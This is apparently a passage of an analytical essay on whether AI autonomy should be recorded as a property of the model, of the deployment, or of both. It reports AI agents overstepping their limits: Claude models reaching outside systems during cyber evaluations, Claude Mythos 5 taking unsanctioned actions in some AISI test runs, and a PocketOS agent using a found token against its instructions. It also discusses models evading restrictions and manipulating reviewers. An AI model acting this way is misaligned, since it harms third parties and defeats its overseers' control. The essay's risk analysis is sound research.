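Apart from questions of definition, the argument for recording autonomy under the model has four premises: capability limits what any deployment can do, configurations are easy to change after release, only the provider can take measures that cover every deployment, and a deployer's controls do not apply to copies of a downloadable model that others run.

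The upper-bound premise can be put precisely. Let R(m, c) be the risk from model m in configuration c. Let R\*(m) be the highest value that R(m, c) takes over all the configurations that people could plausibly build. Then, for every such configuration,

R(m, c) ≤ R\*(m)

R\*(m) does not depend on what any particular deployer chooses. If a provider can show that it is tolerably low, nobody needs to inspect individual deployments for that risk. If no set of tools would let a model break into a power company's network, it makes no difference to the power company whether the shop requires approval.

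The objection is that the bound is becoming difficult to establish. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, hoping to find an upper bound quickly, but couldn't find one. The model completed some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could complete, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written from a security perspective, reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have also saturated, so they no longer show where the models' abilities end. METR's time horizons don't set a bound either, because they don't measure how long an AI can work independently (METR, 2026).

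A supporter can reply that test scores are only one kind of evidence. METR also considered the trend across earlier models and some information from Anthropic, and it saw Mythos 5 misread nuanced instructions and make poor choices in an open-ended research task. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research on frontier projects lasting several weeks. This still puts an upper limit on what the model can do, but the limit rests on judgement and leaves a smaller margin than a test the model clearly fails.

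The bound also does little to rule out accidents that take no special skill. Most models can't cause a catastrophe that requires rare skill, but deleting a database takes one command, and any model fit to use a database client can issue it. R\*(m) is therefore high for the shop's kind of accident even if m is a fairly weak model. A weaker model might well be worse, because it would confuse more customers. In the terms of Wisakanto and colleagues' hazard taxonomy, the bound helps with hazards of competence but does little for hazards of incompetence.

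Those who rely on the premise can largely accept this. The EU's systemic-risk rules and the developers' thresholds concern severe harm that depends on unusual ability. The premise is sound for that purpose, but a general risk taxonomy also has to cover cases like the shop.

### Configurations that change after release

The shop can go from B to A in a few seconds by changing one approval setting, whereas changing what the model can do usually requires more training. An assessment that relies on the approval step may therefore be out of date the same day, and nobody is required to tell the assessor.

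People can also be wrong about how their system is configured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations built by the same partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, after its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. Anyone who had recorded that test as isolated would have been wrong for about seven months. It would have been safer to assume that the model might use all its abilities on real targets.

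The obvious objection is that these incidents show how much the configuration matters, since the same models could not have reached anyone's systems with a working block on internet access. And if people can easily loosen a setting, they can tighten it just as easily, which seems a reason to record it.

In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, set Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Internet access made those actions possible, but it doesn't explain why they occurred in only 9 runs. Part of the explanation must be the model's propensity to go beyond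 the scope of its task, which the testers had not authorised it to do in any run.

How to divide the blame between model and configuration is already publicly disputed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a criticism by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI safety policy, of a letter to Congress in which Anthropic attributed incidents of this sort to misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. A developer has an interest in recording such an incident under deployment, and a deployer has the opposite interest.

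The reply to the objection is that a provider has to decide whether to release a model before its customers have configured anything, so it needs an assessment that covers their likely choices and mistakes. This is a good argument for testing capability before release, but it doesn't remove the need to record the configuration once somebody has chosen one.

### What only the provider can do

If ten thousand businesses use the same model, each can withdraw write access only from its own agent. The provider can retrain the model, delay its release or refuse to sell it to certain customers, and the effects reach every deployment at once. The Annex XIII designation likewise puts duties on one company instead of on everyone who builds with its model.

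When a provider can act on every deployment, its mistakes also reach every deployment. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company had disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier connected with chemical and biological risks, which it had not noticed earlier. A provider also cannot know local facts, such as that the shop has no backup of its order book or that the person who approves the merges has stopped reading them.

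Some of what a provider controls is not part of the model. Anthropic makes approval the default in Claude Code through the harness, and that choice affects a great many deployments at once. A provider that serves its model over the internet can also monitor use or limit access without altering the trained network. This control supports giving providers responsibility, but it does not establish that autonomy is a property of the model.

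A supporter could answer that when the deployer is the danger, someone else has to be responsible. The shop wants its data intact, so it has reason to restrict its agent, but a criminal group using an agent for fraud wants it to act freely and will not add an approval step to protect its victims. For deliberate misuse, the provider may be the last party with the means and the will to prevent harm. I give this reply more weight than the original premise, but it applies only to hostile deployers, and careless ones probably account for most incidents like the shop's.

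### Controls that stay behind

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so that anyone can download and run a copy. The download doesn't include the approval step in configuration B, which is part of the harness, or the read-only login in configuration C, which is part of the shop's database. Whoever runs the copy writes the instructions, connects the tools and decides whether a person has to approve anything. The developer usually can't withdraw the copy or see what it is doing.

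Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the abilities it acquired in training, including any ability to carry out long tasks unaided. A record of the model's autonomous capability therefore applies to every copy, at least as a starting point, while a record of the autonomy a deployer grants it applies to only one installation.

Safeguards trained into the model are not secure either, because anyone who has the weights can train it further and weaken its tendency to refuse or to stop and ask. Further training can also add skills. A developer may therefore find the model's good behaviour no more reliable than the deployer's approval step.

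This objection does not refute the premise, and in one way strengthens it. If neither the deployer's controls nor the trained refusals are sure to survive, the developer has to give most weight to what the model can do, and has to determine that before publishing it. But a downloaded copy still does nothing until somebody runs it. If the shop runs an open-weight model with a read-only login, its agent is in configuration C, and less restricted copies elsewhere do not put the shop's orders at risk.

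### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much a real safety argument can depend on capability. A developer can argue that its models will not cause a catastrophe because they are unable to, because they are not inclined to, or because safeguards would stop them. Anthropic's August 2026 report makes all three arguments. It says that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring and other controls would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

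In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that this risk was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

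The review was relatively lightweight. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Because they had limited means of checking the company's account, their doubts about its methods are better supported than their agreement with its conclusion.

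Their reasoning follows a pattern in METR's earlier work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied partly on the limited capabilities of the models it covered, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this claim, but accepted it because other evidence indicated that the model was not capable enough.

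The reviewers thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because of limits on what the models could do. This is good evidence for tracking capability, since a record of only the permissions and monitoring around the models would have left that reason out. Propensities are hard to measure and safeguards can be weaker than they look, so a clear limit on what a model can do may be the most dependable part of an argument that its risk is low.

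But this kind of limit lasts only until the models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after METR received extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models available in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Once limited capability no longer rules out a catastrophe, the case for safety has to rest on propensities and safeguards, the parts of the argument that Jurkovic and colleagues found less convincing.

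### Why a bound does not settle the placement

If R\*(m) is low, R(m, c) is low in every configuration, and an assessor can ignore the differences between them. If R\*(m) is high, some possible configuration is dangerous, but an assessor can't tell from R\*(m) which one it is or whether anyone is using it. The shop's model has the same R\*(m) in A, B and C, so to find out whether the order book is at risk, an assessor has to know about the write access, the approval step and the backup.

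The other premises have a similar limit. Settings are easy to change, which is a reason to test the model in more than one configuration. The provider's reach is a reason to give the provider duties, and the spread of open weights is a reason to decide early. These reasons concern who should assess a model and when, but none of them makes a permission part of the trained network.

A taxonomy can list autonomous capability under the model without also listing granted autonomy there. If it has a single "autonomy" entry and fills it with the model's maximum, a shop's entry stays the same after it withdraws the model's write access. The entry then doesn't reflect the safeguard the shop can apply most quickly, and the provider can't use it to distinguish a customer who has restricted a powerful model from one who has let it run freely.

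## The case for treating autonomy as a property of the deployment

A shop can withdraw its AI agent's write access in a minute. The agent then does less on its own, although the model is the same. Supporters of the deployment position generalise from cases like this and treat autonomy as something people decide when they build and deploy an agent.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade an agent by what its user does. Their running example varies the user's role while holding the model, tools, environment and request fixed. The model can operate a computer through its graphical interface. It shares a machine with the user, where it can browse the web, run code and write documents. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out.

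| Level | User's role | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on request and offers code completions. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and direction. The user can comment or pause it but cannot take over. |
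| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires approval. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch. |

A capable agent can operate at a low level of autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action, and a less capable one can operate at a high level on simple, well-defined tasks. Feng and colleagues don't treat higher levels as better, and they recommend lower ones where users want to learn a skill or mistakes are costly. They think the risks of level 5 may usually outweigh its benefits, with possible exceptions for closed environments and tasks so complex that user intervention would worsen the result.

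These sketched scenarios make it plausible that one model could support all five designs, but they give no evidence of how well each would work. The levels are also coarse for the shop's purposes. Configurations A and B could both count as level 4, because even in A the agent stops to ask about accounts it cannot match. They differ in how many actions need approval, which the levels don't measure.

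### Certificates for a level of autonomy

If autonomy is a design decision, other people need a way to find out what the developer decided. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its technical specification (its model, prompts and tools) and its environment. A third party, such as the UK AI Security Institute, METR or a private company, would issue them.

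The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which use argument and evidence to support the claim that a system is safe in a given context. The issuer would run its own private tests, then grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. A change to the agent's tools or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it. One example in the proposal is a new tool that can manipulate a database, which is roughly what the shop adds when it moves from C to B.

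The move from B to A is the harder case, as it adds no tool. The certificate goes to the developer of the coding product, but the shop can turn off approval itself. Either the product has to lock that setting, or the issuer has to certify the loosest setting a customer can choose. Under the second option, most coding products would probably get the same high level, and a buyer would learn very little from the certificate.

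Certificates also need a test that measures design separately from ability. Lassiter and Bent find that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Feng and colleagues accept scoring an agent's code only as a preliminary check, since it misses how the agent and user interact. They suggest "assisted evaluation" instead:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate T, it is at level 5.
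2. If it falls short, a user gives it the help typical of level 4, such as approvals, and then of level 3, and so on down.
3. The agent's level is the one at which it first reaches T.

An agent whose harness waits for approval would fail the first round and pass the second, so the test detects the approval step in B. But an agent that needs advice because its model is weak would get the same low level as a strong agent whose developer built it to ask for advice. The score therefore mixes the design decision with the capability it was supposed to leave out.

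### Hazards that need surroundings

Safety engineers have a more general argument for the deployment position. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts two ways of assessing AI. Traditional safety engineering is "downstream" because it assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on the most advanced models is usually "upstream" and considers matters beyond any one application, such as whether a model can evade human control.

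On the downstream view, a hazard includes the surroundings, so no component is hazardous on its own. If the shop's agent confuses two customers while working on a spare copy of the database, nobody loses an order. The same error becomes hazardous when the agent is connected to the live database and the shop has no backup.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, adds that a system can cause harm while doing what its designers intended. Suppose the shop's rules require the agent to merge accounts that share an address and a surname. A correct merge could show one member of a household what another has ordered. A test of the model's accuracy would count the merge as a success, and only someone who knew about the shop's customers would notice the problem.

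Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, apply similar reasoning to misuse. Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email can be ordinary text about a deadline. The malicious part is the web page or the file, which the model writing the email has no access to. A model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

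They limit the claim in several ways. The essay is mostly about misuse, and they think the argument applies "less strongly" to many other failures, including accidents. They make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also want outside experts to keep testing what models enable attackers to do, as an early warning, which is a reason to record capability somewhere. O'Keefe's May 2024 reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the system or deployment level, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Because the original essay makes exceptions, the two positions are closer than the essays' titles suggest.

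The essay is about safety in general, so it supports the deployment position on autonomy only indirectly. Its central point is that a model lacks the information to judge whether an action is harmful. This was more true of a chatbot in early 2024 than of an agent that can read files. The shop's agent could look for a backup before deleting anything, if someone gave it access to the backup storage. But an attacker can still split a job into harmless-looking parts and give each to a separate agent.

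### The precedent of automated driving

The car industry has classified automation for longer than AI developers have. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the industry's six levels. At level 0 the driver does everything. A level 1 feature controls either steering or speed, and a level 2 feature controls both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the feature does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. A level 4 feature also brings the car to a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong, and a level 5 feature does all of this wherever a typical human driver could drive.

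SAE International's levels of driving automation apply to the feature in use, not to the car. In SAE's example, one vehicle can have adaptive cruise control at level 1, highway assistance at level 2, a traffic-jam feature at level 3 and automated parking at level 4, even if all four share much of the same hardware and software. A supporter of the deployment position can argue that a model's level of autonomy likewise depends on its configuration.

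Every feature below level 5 also has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its maker designed it to work, such as types of road, weather, time of day and speed. SAE International calls the combination of level and domain a "usage specification" and considers both necessary to describe a feature accurately. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades because their surroundings are so simple. A level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather needs much better technology than the shuttles do. So a high level does not imply a capable system, and Feng and colleagues say the same about agents.

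Other rules in the standard fit the deployment position less well. A level 4 feature remains at level 4 when its manufacturer tests it on public roads with a driver supervising, because the level reflects what the manufacturer designed it to do. A feature able to drive anywhere in the United States can count as level 5 even if the law bars it from crossing into Canada. By analogy, a coding agent built to run unattended would keep its level when the shop adds an approval step, and A and B would have the same level. The standard also assigns roles by design, so a level 3 user who falls asleep is still the person expected to take over. The shop's employee would likewise count as a reviewer even after approving four hundred changes without reading them.

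The precedent therefore supports recording autonomy for a designed product, which lies between the trained network and the individual deployment. The manufacturer sets both the level and the domain. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because people use it inconsistently. It notes that robotics and AI researchers long used the word for systems with both the "ability and authority" to make decisions independently, which covers both autonomous capability and granted autonomy.

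Khlaaf proposes operational design domains for AI systems in general, arguing that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task. Khlaaf compares this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a generic aircraft. A model that businesses use in many fields would need a risk assessment for each intended use.

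The proposed domain has five categories: the application, the users and other people involved, the "vector" (the part of the system through which harm could arise), protected characteristics such as age or race, and assets. An assessor goes through them for each hazard, rates its probability and severity, chooses mitigations and then rates it again. For the shop, an entry might read:

- **Hazard:** the agent merges two different customers
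- **Trigger:** they share an email address
- **Application:** commerce
- **People:** a reviewer whose role is to correct errors
- **Vector:** the database interface
- **Protected characteristic:** none
- **Asset:** customer data

The entry for people is useful because Khlaaf asks what a human in the loop is there to do, and distinguishes correcting errors from other roles, such as being accountable for them. A shop that cannot answer this has probably added the approval step without deciding how carefully anyone should read the changes. But the scheme has no category for permissions, so an assessor could describe write access under the interface or forget it. Khlaaf wrote in March 2023, with systems such as GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion in mind, and mainly uses the domain to organise a risk assessment. In cars, the domain is also a limit that level 3 and 4 features are supposed to enforce, by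 not starting outside it. The shop would have to build that limit itself, for example with a restricted login.

### Liability that follows control

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, uses British vehicle law to work out who should pay when an agent causes harm. By its account, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 protects users from civil claims when they have no effective control over the vehicle, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does the same for criminal liability. Insurers compensate victims quickly, then recover the money from whoever could best have prevented the harm.

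They propose five levels for agents and would shift liability from the user towards the developer as the user's control decreases. "Developer" covers both whoever trained the model and whoever built the software around it. Liability mostly stays with the user at levels 1 and 2. At level 5, they suggest that courts might hold developers liable even without proof of carelessness. The brief is inconsistent about level 3, where liability starts to shift according to the summary but stays with users according to the main text. This inconsistency matters for configuration B because their examples of level 3 and 4 agents include some that need approval for financial transactions.

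Besides who controls when and how the agent acts, the levels also depend on how general its functions are and which tools and environments it can reach. An agent could move up a level because it gained access to the open web, even if its user still approved as many of its actions as before.

Their proposal shows that someone can classify autonomy by deployment and still hold the developer responsible. But a simple rule that less control means less liability would favour the shop in A, where nobody at the shop reviews the agent's changes, even though the shop turned the review off. Soder and colleagues call this problem moral hazard. They would leave some liability with both parties and expect users to take care when they choose and deploy an agent. A rule for agents would need to distinguish users who could not have kept control from users who gave it up.

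They also point out that the 2024 Act requires vehicles to have official authorisation, that agents have no equivalent, and that there was little evidence of how well the Act worked when they wrote. The Act is a useful model for drafting rules, but it is not yet evidence that dividing liability this way reduces harm.

### How far ability and permission separate

The case for treating autonomy as a property of the deployment depends on four claims: that people can change how autonomously a model works without retraining it, that whether its actions cause harm depends on the setting in which the model acts, that the limits people set in a deployment hold, and that somebody knows each deployment well enough to set sensible limits.

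The claim about surroundings is true, but it doesn't distinguish autonomy from skills such as hacking. A model that is good at hacking does no harm without a network to attack, so the same reasoning would make hacking skill a property of the deployment too. If autonomy belongs under deployment and hacking skill does not, the reason must be that people set autonomy directly, through permissions and approval steps.

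They can do so only up to a point. Let k be the largest job that a model can reliably finish without help, and g the largest job that its owner lets it attempt before anyone checks. The useful work it can do between checks is then at most

min(k, g)

Suppose a weak model can reliably merge only ten records in a row, and a shop lets it work through ten thousand. A critic could fairly say this agent is merely unsupervised, not autonomous in any useful sense.

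For a risk taxonomy, though, the records beyond the tenth are the ones that matter. If the weak model gets 20 merges in a thousand wrong and a stronger one gets 1 wrong, then over ten thousand unchecked records the weak model would damage about 200 and the stronger one about 10. Permission does the most damage where it exceeds ability, so an assessor has good reason to record it even for a poor model. The critic is right about harm that takes skill. A weak model with internet access and no approval step is still unlikely to break into a power company, yet an assessor who recorded only permissions would rate it the same as a strong model with the same access. Zheng and colleagues' two scales would show the difference.

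The higher levels of autonomy also require particular abilities. Feng and colleagues note that a level 3 agent needs some idea of what its user knows and when to ask, and that a level 4 agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. A developer can design the shop's agent to ask before risky merges, but this works only if the model recognises a risky merge.

### Limits that a model gets around

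A more serious objection is that a model may exceed its permissions. The PocketOS agent used a token it had found to act against its instructions, and Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its authorised task in some runs of the UK AI Security Institute's exercise. A record of the autonomy those agents were meant to have would have understated the autonomy they exercised.

Supporters can answer that an assessor should record the limits that other software enforces and disregard those that are only instructions to the model. On that basis, PocketOS had granted its agent a great deal of autonomy without knowing it. This answer works well for the token but less well as models improve, because whether a barrier holds depends partly on the model it restricts. A restricted login may stop a model that tries once and gives up, but not one that searches the shop's files for a better password. Reviewers are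 a barrier too, and Feng and colleagues ask how a misaligned agent might exploit inattentive users, gradually persuading them to approve riskier actions. To know how much autonomy a deployment grants, an assessor therefore needs an estimate of the model's ability and tendency to get around limits. Of the objections to the deployment position, this is the strongest one against a record that leaves the model out.

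### Who can see the deployments and set the limits

A general-purpose model can be deployed in more configurations than anyone could assess. If a product has 20 tools, and the user can set each one to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", there are 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) combinations, not counting differences in what the tools connect to. The model's provider never sees most of the configurations in use.

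Certificates reduce this problem by setting a ceiling. Let C be the set of configurations that a certificate allows for model m. The issuer then needs to show only that the highest risk within C is tolerable, and

max R(m, c) over c in C ≤ R\*(m)

because C leaves out some of the configurations that people could plausibly build. The bound can be much lower than R\*(m) if C excludes, for example, unapproved changes to live data. But it protects the shop only while the product keeps its customers inside C. It also brings back a worst-case assessment of the model, though over a smaller set of configurations.

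Assessing each intended use separately, as Khlaaf proposes, would be more precise but much more expensive, so it suits a hospital or a power company better than ten thousand small shops. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor for misuse and report it, arguing that it is easier to spot a pattern across an account's many queries than to judge each query as it arrives. This would show providers some of what their customers do, but it would not cover a shop that runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

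Finally, deployers may not know enough to set good limits. A shop's owner may not realise that a login for merging customer records can also delete the table of orders. Even the specialists who built cybersecurity evaluations for Anthropic misconfigured the evaluations' internet access. In the automotive system, the manufacturer defines the safe conditions for a feature and explains them, for example in the owner's manual, and the driver decides whether to turn the feature on. Soder and colleagues similarly expect developers to tell users how an agent performs and to build in opportunities for oversight.

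The maker of a coding product could do the same by shipping it with approval turned on and with a login that can change only the tables a job needs. The maker would still not know whether the shop has a backup, but it could have the harness require the date of the latest one before allowing unapproved changes.

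## The case for recording capability and granted autonomy separately

The third position is to record separately what a model can do and what it is allowed to do. A record of the most a model can do won't reflect a shop's decision to remove its agent's write access, and a record of permissions doesn't show whether the model could get around them. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues drew a similar distinction in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). They argued that the word "autonomy" mixes self-sufficiency, a machine's capability to take care of itself, with self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Neither implies the other. Because a failure would have been so costly, NASA had a large team of engineers micromanage its early Mars rovers, which could do more on their own than the agency allowed. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite mistake,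 over-trust, is to let a machine act freely in a situation beyond its abilities.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes AI systems that are given more autonomy than their capabilities justify and others that are given less than they could handle. A single autonomy score might place both in the middle of the scale, although the over-trusted system needs tighter limits and the under-used one may be ready for looser ones.

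### Two scales and a cap

In July 2026, Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil turned this distinction into a procedure for deploying agents. They rate each system on two scales, one for what it can technically do (C1 to C5) and one for what the organisation allows it to do (A1 to A5).

| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applies a single method, such as a statistical model that forecasts a market | Reactive execution |
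| 2 | Combines several tools and sources, such as that model, news sentiment and company knowledge, but with limited planning and action | Decision support: the system advises and people act |
| 3 | "Junior operator": plans, calls tools and acts on a task such as "analyze this dataset" | Supervised action: a person monitors results and approves consequential actions |
| 4 | "Senior operator": plans and completes open-ended work from a goal such as "build a market analysis report" | Goal-directed autonomy: the system runs open-ended work without supervision |
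| 5 | Manager: works independently for long periods, monitoring itself and adapting | Delegated operational authority |

The capability rating comes first and caps the permission, so a C3 system should not run above A3. A risk assessment then sets the permission at or below that cap. It considers how much damage an error could do, whether people could reverse it, whether they can check the system's output independently, and whether the organisation is ready to supervise the system. If r is the highest level that the risk assessment supports, the rule amounts to

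A = min(C, r)

A system may run at its cap if the organisation understands the risks well and manages them adequately. When circumstances change, the organisation can revise r without changing C.

### A repair system and an adviser

Zheng and colleagues apply the procedure to two systems in use. The first finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling operations. A supervisor agent takes a request in ordinary language and passes it to specialised sub-agents. One finds the gap, another reads the job logs to work out the cause, and a third starts a job that fills in the missing data. They rate the system C4 because it breaks a goal into steps and coordinates the tools for each one, but not C5, because it doesn't continuously monitor itself and adapt.

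ExxonMobil runs the system at A3. An unsupervised repair can corrupt downstream data pipelines, introduce errors that nobody notices, or waste computing time, so a supervisor monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can step in or reverse them. The risk assessment supports A3 rather than a lower level because staff can check the output against known data, each sub-agent reasons over only three or four steps, and the repairs are reversible. Reversing a repair would presumably not undo a decision that somebody had already based on the corrupted data. Zheng and colleagues consider A2 a workable alternative, in which the system would recommend repairs and people would carry them out.

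The second system advises oil and gas field engineers who have to review about 20,000 free-text field reports a year. It searches databases and operating procedures, reads engineering drawings and pump charts, and runs physics-based calculations to size equipment. It gets C3 because it sends each question to one specialist and doesn't plan across several.

This system runs at A2, so it recommends and the engineers decide. Nobody can check its recommendations against a known right answer, many of them call for engineering judgement, and the company can't undo the mistake once the wrong equipment is installed down a well. At A2, a failure is a bad recommendation, which an engineer has a chance to catch. Parts of the work could later move up to A3 if they are reversible and have reliable automatic checks.

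### What a single score would hide

The repair system is one level above the adviser on both scales, so either scale alone would rank them in the same order. The benefit of a second scale is clearer in the alternative that Zheng and colleagues mention, in which the repair system is at A2. The two systems would then look the same in a record of permissions alone. Yet if someone later raised both to A4, the repair system would be working within its rated ability and the adviser would be working one level above its own. A record of capability alone would also be incomplete, because it would show C4 whether the repair system starts jobs or only suggests them.

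Averaging the scales would be worse because it would give very different systems the same score. A system at C4 and A2 and one at C2 and A4 both average 3, but the first is a capable system under tight restrictions and the second is a weak one that nobody supervises.

The shop's three configurations fit the permission scale reasonably well. Configuration C, where the agent can only propose a script, is A2, and Configuration B, where each change needs approval, is A3. Configuration A is closest to A4, although merging customer records is not very open-ended work. If the shop switched to a cheaper and weaker model but kept its settings, only the capability rating would fall, and the owner would know to reconsider the settings.

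A risk taxonomy could use both scales but should not adopt Zheng and colleagues' cap, which forbids an organisation from running a C2 system at A4. Some careless organisations will do so anyway, and their risk registers need to be able to record that combination because granted autonomy does the most damage where it exceeds capability.

### Ability and permission, or model and deployment

Zheng and colleagues rate the capability (C) of the whole composed system, including its tools, so the division between C and A does not match the division between model and deployment. They put each sub-agent of the repair system at C3 and the combination at C4, because the supervisor agent plans across the sub-agents. A software team could therefore raise a system's capability level by adding a supervisor, without retraining any model. Of the four layers that Anthropic distinguishes in an agent (model,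 harness, tools and environment), at least the first three contribute to C.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, which also assesses whole agentic systems, supports rating capability this way. It argues that capabilities are a more useful unit than individual tools. For example, a single connector to the code-hosting service GitHub lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit code. But its framework counts altering an agent's permissions as a capability. An agent that could do this could change its own entry on the second scale, and the organisation could no longer rely on the A level it had assigned.

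In configuration C, the shop's agent has no tool that can write to the database, and assessors might disagree about how to record this. One might lower the capability rating because the composed system can't write, while another might keep that rating and lower the permission because the shop withheld the access. Zheng and colleagues' treatment of the repair system at A2 supports the second reading where the tool exists and the organisation forbids its use, but it gives less guidance where nobody installed the tool.

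A taxonomy that assigns risks to owners needs to separate what the provider's training contributes to capability from what the deployer's tools contribute, because a combined rating doesn't show which of them should act. A company that builds and runs its own agents can use a combined rating, because it mainly wants to know what the whole system can do.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose three records for robots instead of two, covering the model, the integrated system and the permission to operate. An AI laboratory or a benchmark consortium would test how safely the model responds to physical constraints, and an independent body would certify the integrated system. The operator of a site, through a named responsible person, would then authorise one robot to do one class of task at that site. Because this authorisation, which they call a grant, applies to a single site, the same robot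 could have a high autonomy level in a warehouse and a low one in a care home.

The proposal is untested, and it comes from a company, Wybe Labs, that designed two of the three parts. Its categories also sometimes overlap. For example, if a care-home resident asks a robot for insulin, the robot should decline and alert the nursing staff. The certificate would score this as a cognitive capability, although whether the robot declines depends partly on its propensities.

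Zheng and colleagues' scales have further weaknesses. The cap compares a C level with an A level, so it works only if the two scales line up. Zheng and colleagues let other organisations merge levels, such as C1 and C2, but doing so on one scale and renumbering it would change the cap even though no system had changed. They also do not report how often people who rate the same system independently choose the same level (inter-coder agreement), and they leave variation in the ratings to future work. They describe the oil-field adviser as C3 with emerging characteristics of C4, so another rater might well have chosen C4.

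Both scales also assume that a system has one level at a time. A US Defense Science Board task force, discussed by Bradshaw and colleagues, recommended abandoning the debate over levels of autonomy, partly because a mission consists of many functions running at once, each with its own division of work between people and machines. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents that uses Feng and colleagues' levels, found that most agents operate across a range of levels. A commercial product might be at level 1 in ordinary chat and anywhere from 3 to 5 in extended research. Eide and Holt's grants avoid the problem because they record permission for each task and site.

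### Capabilities, affordances and propensities

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) gives a more detailed separation. It traces the causes of an AI system's effects backwards, so that auditors can check each one. The effects come from the system's behaviours, which depend on its capabilities and propensities and on the affordances available to it.

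They divide capabilities into three sets. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any affordances at all. Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities add whatever it could do with affordances that it could obtain from its current position. The sets are nested:

contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute

A model that can browse the web but has no internet connection has the absolute capability to browse but not the contextual capability. If a language model can't add two six-digit numbers itself but can browse to an online calculator, the addition is a reachable capability.

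The shop's agent has the absolute capability to change the live database in every configuration. In A, this is also a contextual capability. In C it is not, because the agent has no write access, but it would be reachable if someone had left a password in a file the agent can read. Something similar happened with the access token at PocketOS. A record of what the agent "can" and "may" do would have missed the danger if both entries described the task as the company understood it. To find out what the agent could reach, the company would have had to search the files for tokens.

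Recording the two separately also helps with the objection that models may get around their limits. An assessor can record a limit without trusting it to hold. The contextual set shows the limit's effect, and the difference between that set and the reachable set shows how far the system could get past the limit. The reachable set is hard to estimate, though, because it depends on the system's surroundings and resourcefulness.

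Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit before anyone expands a system's affordances, for example by connecting it to the internet or releasing it to more people. Under that rule, the shop's move from C to A would need an audit even though the model had not changed. They wrote with catastrophic risks in mind, so a shop would need only a much lighter audit.

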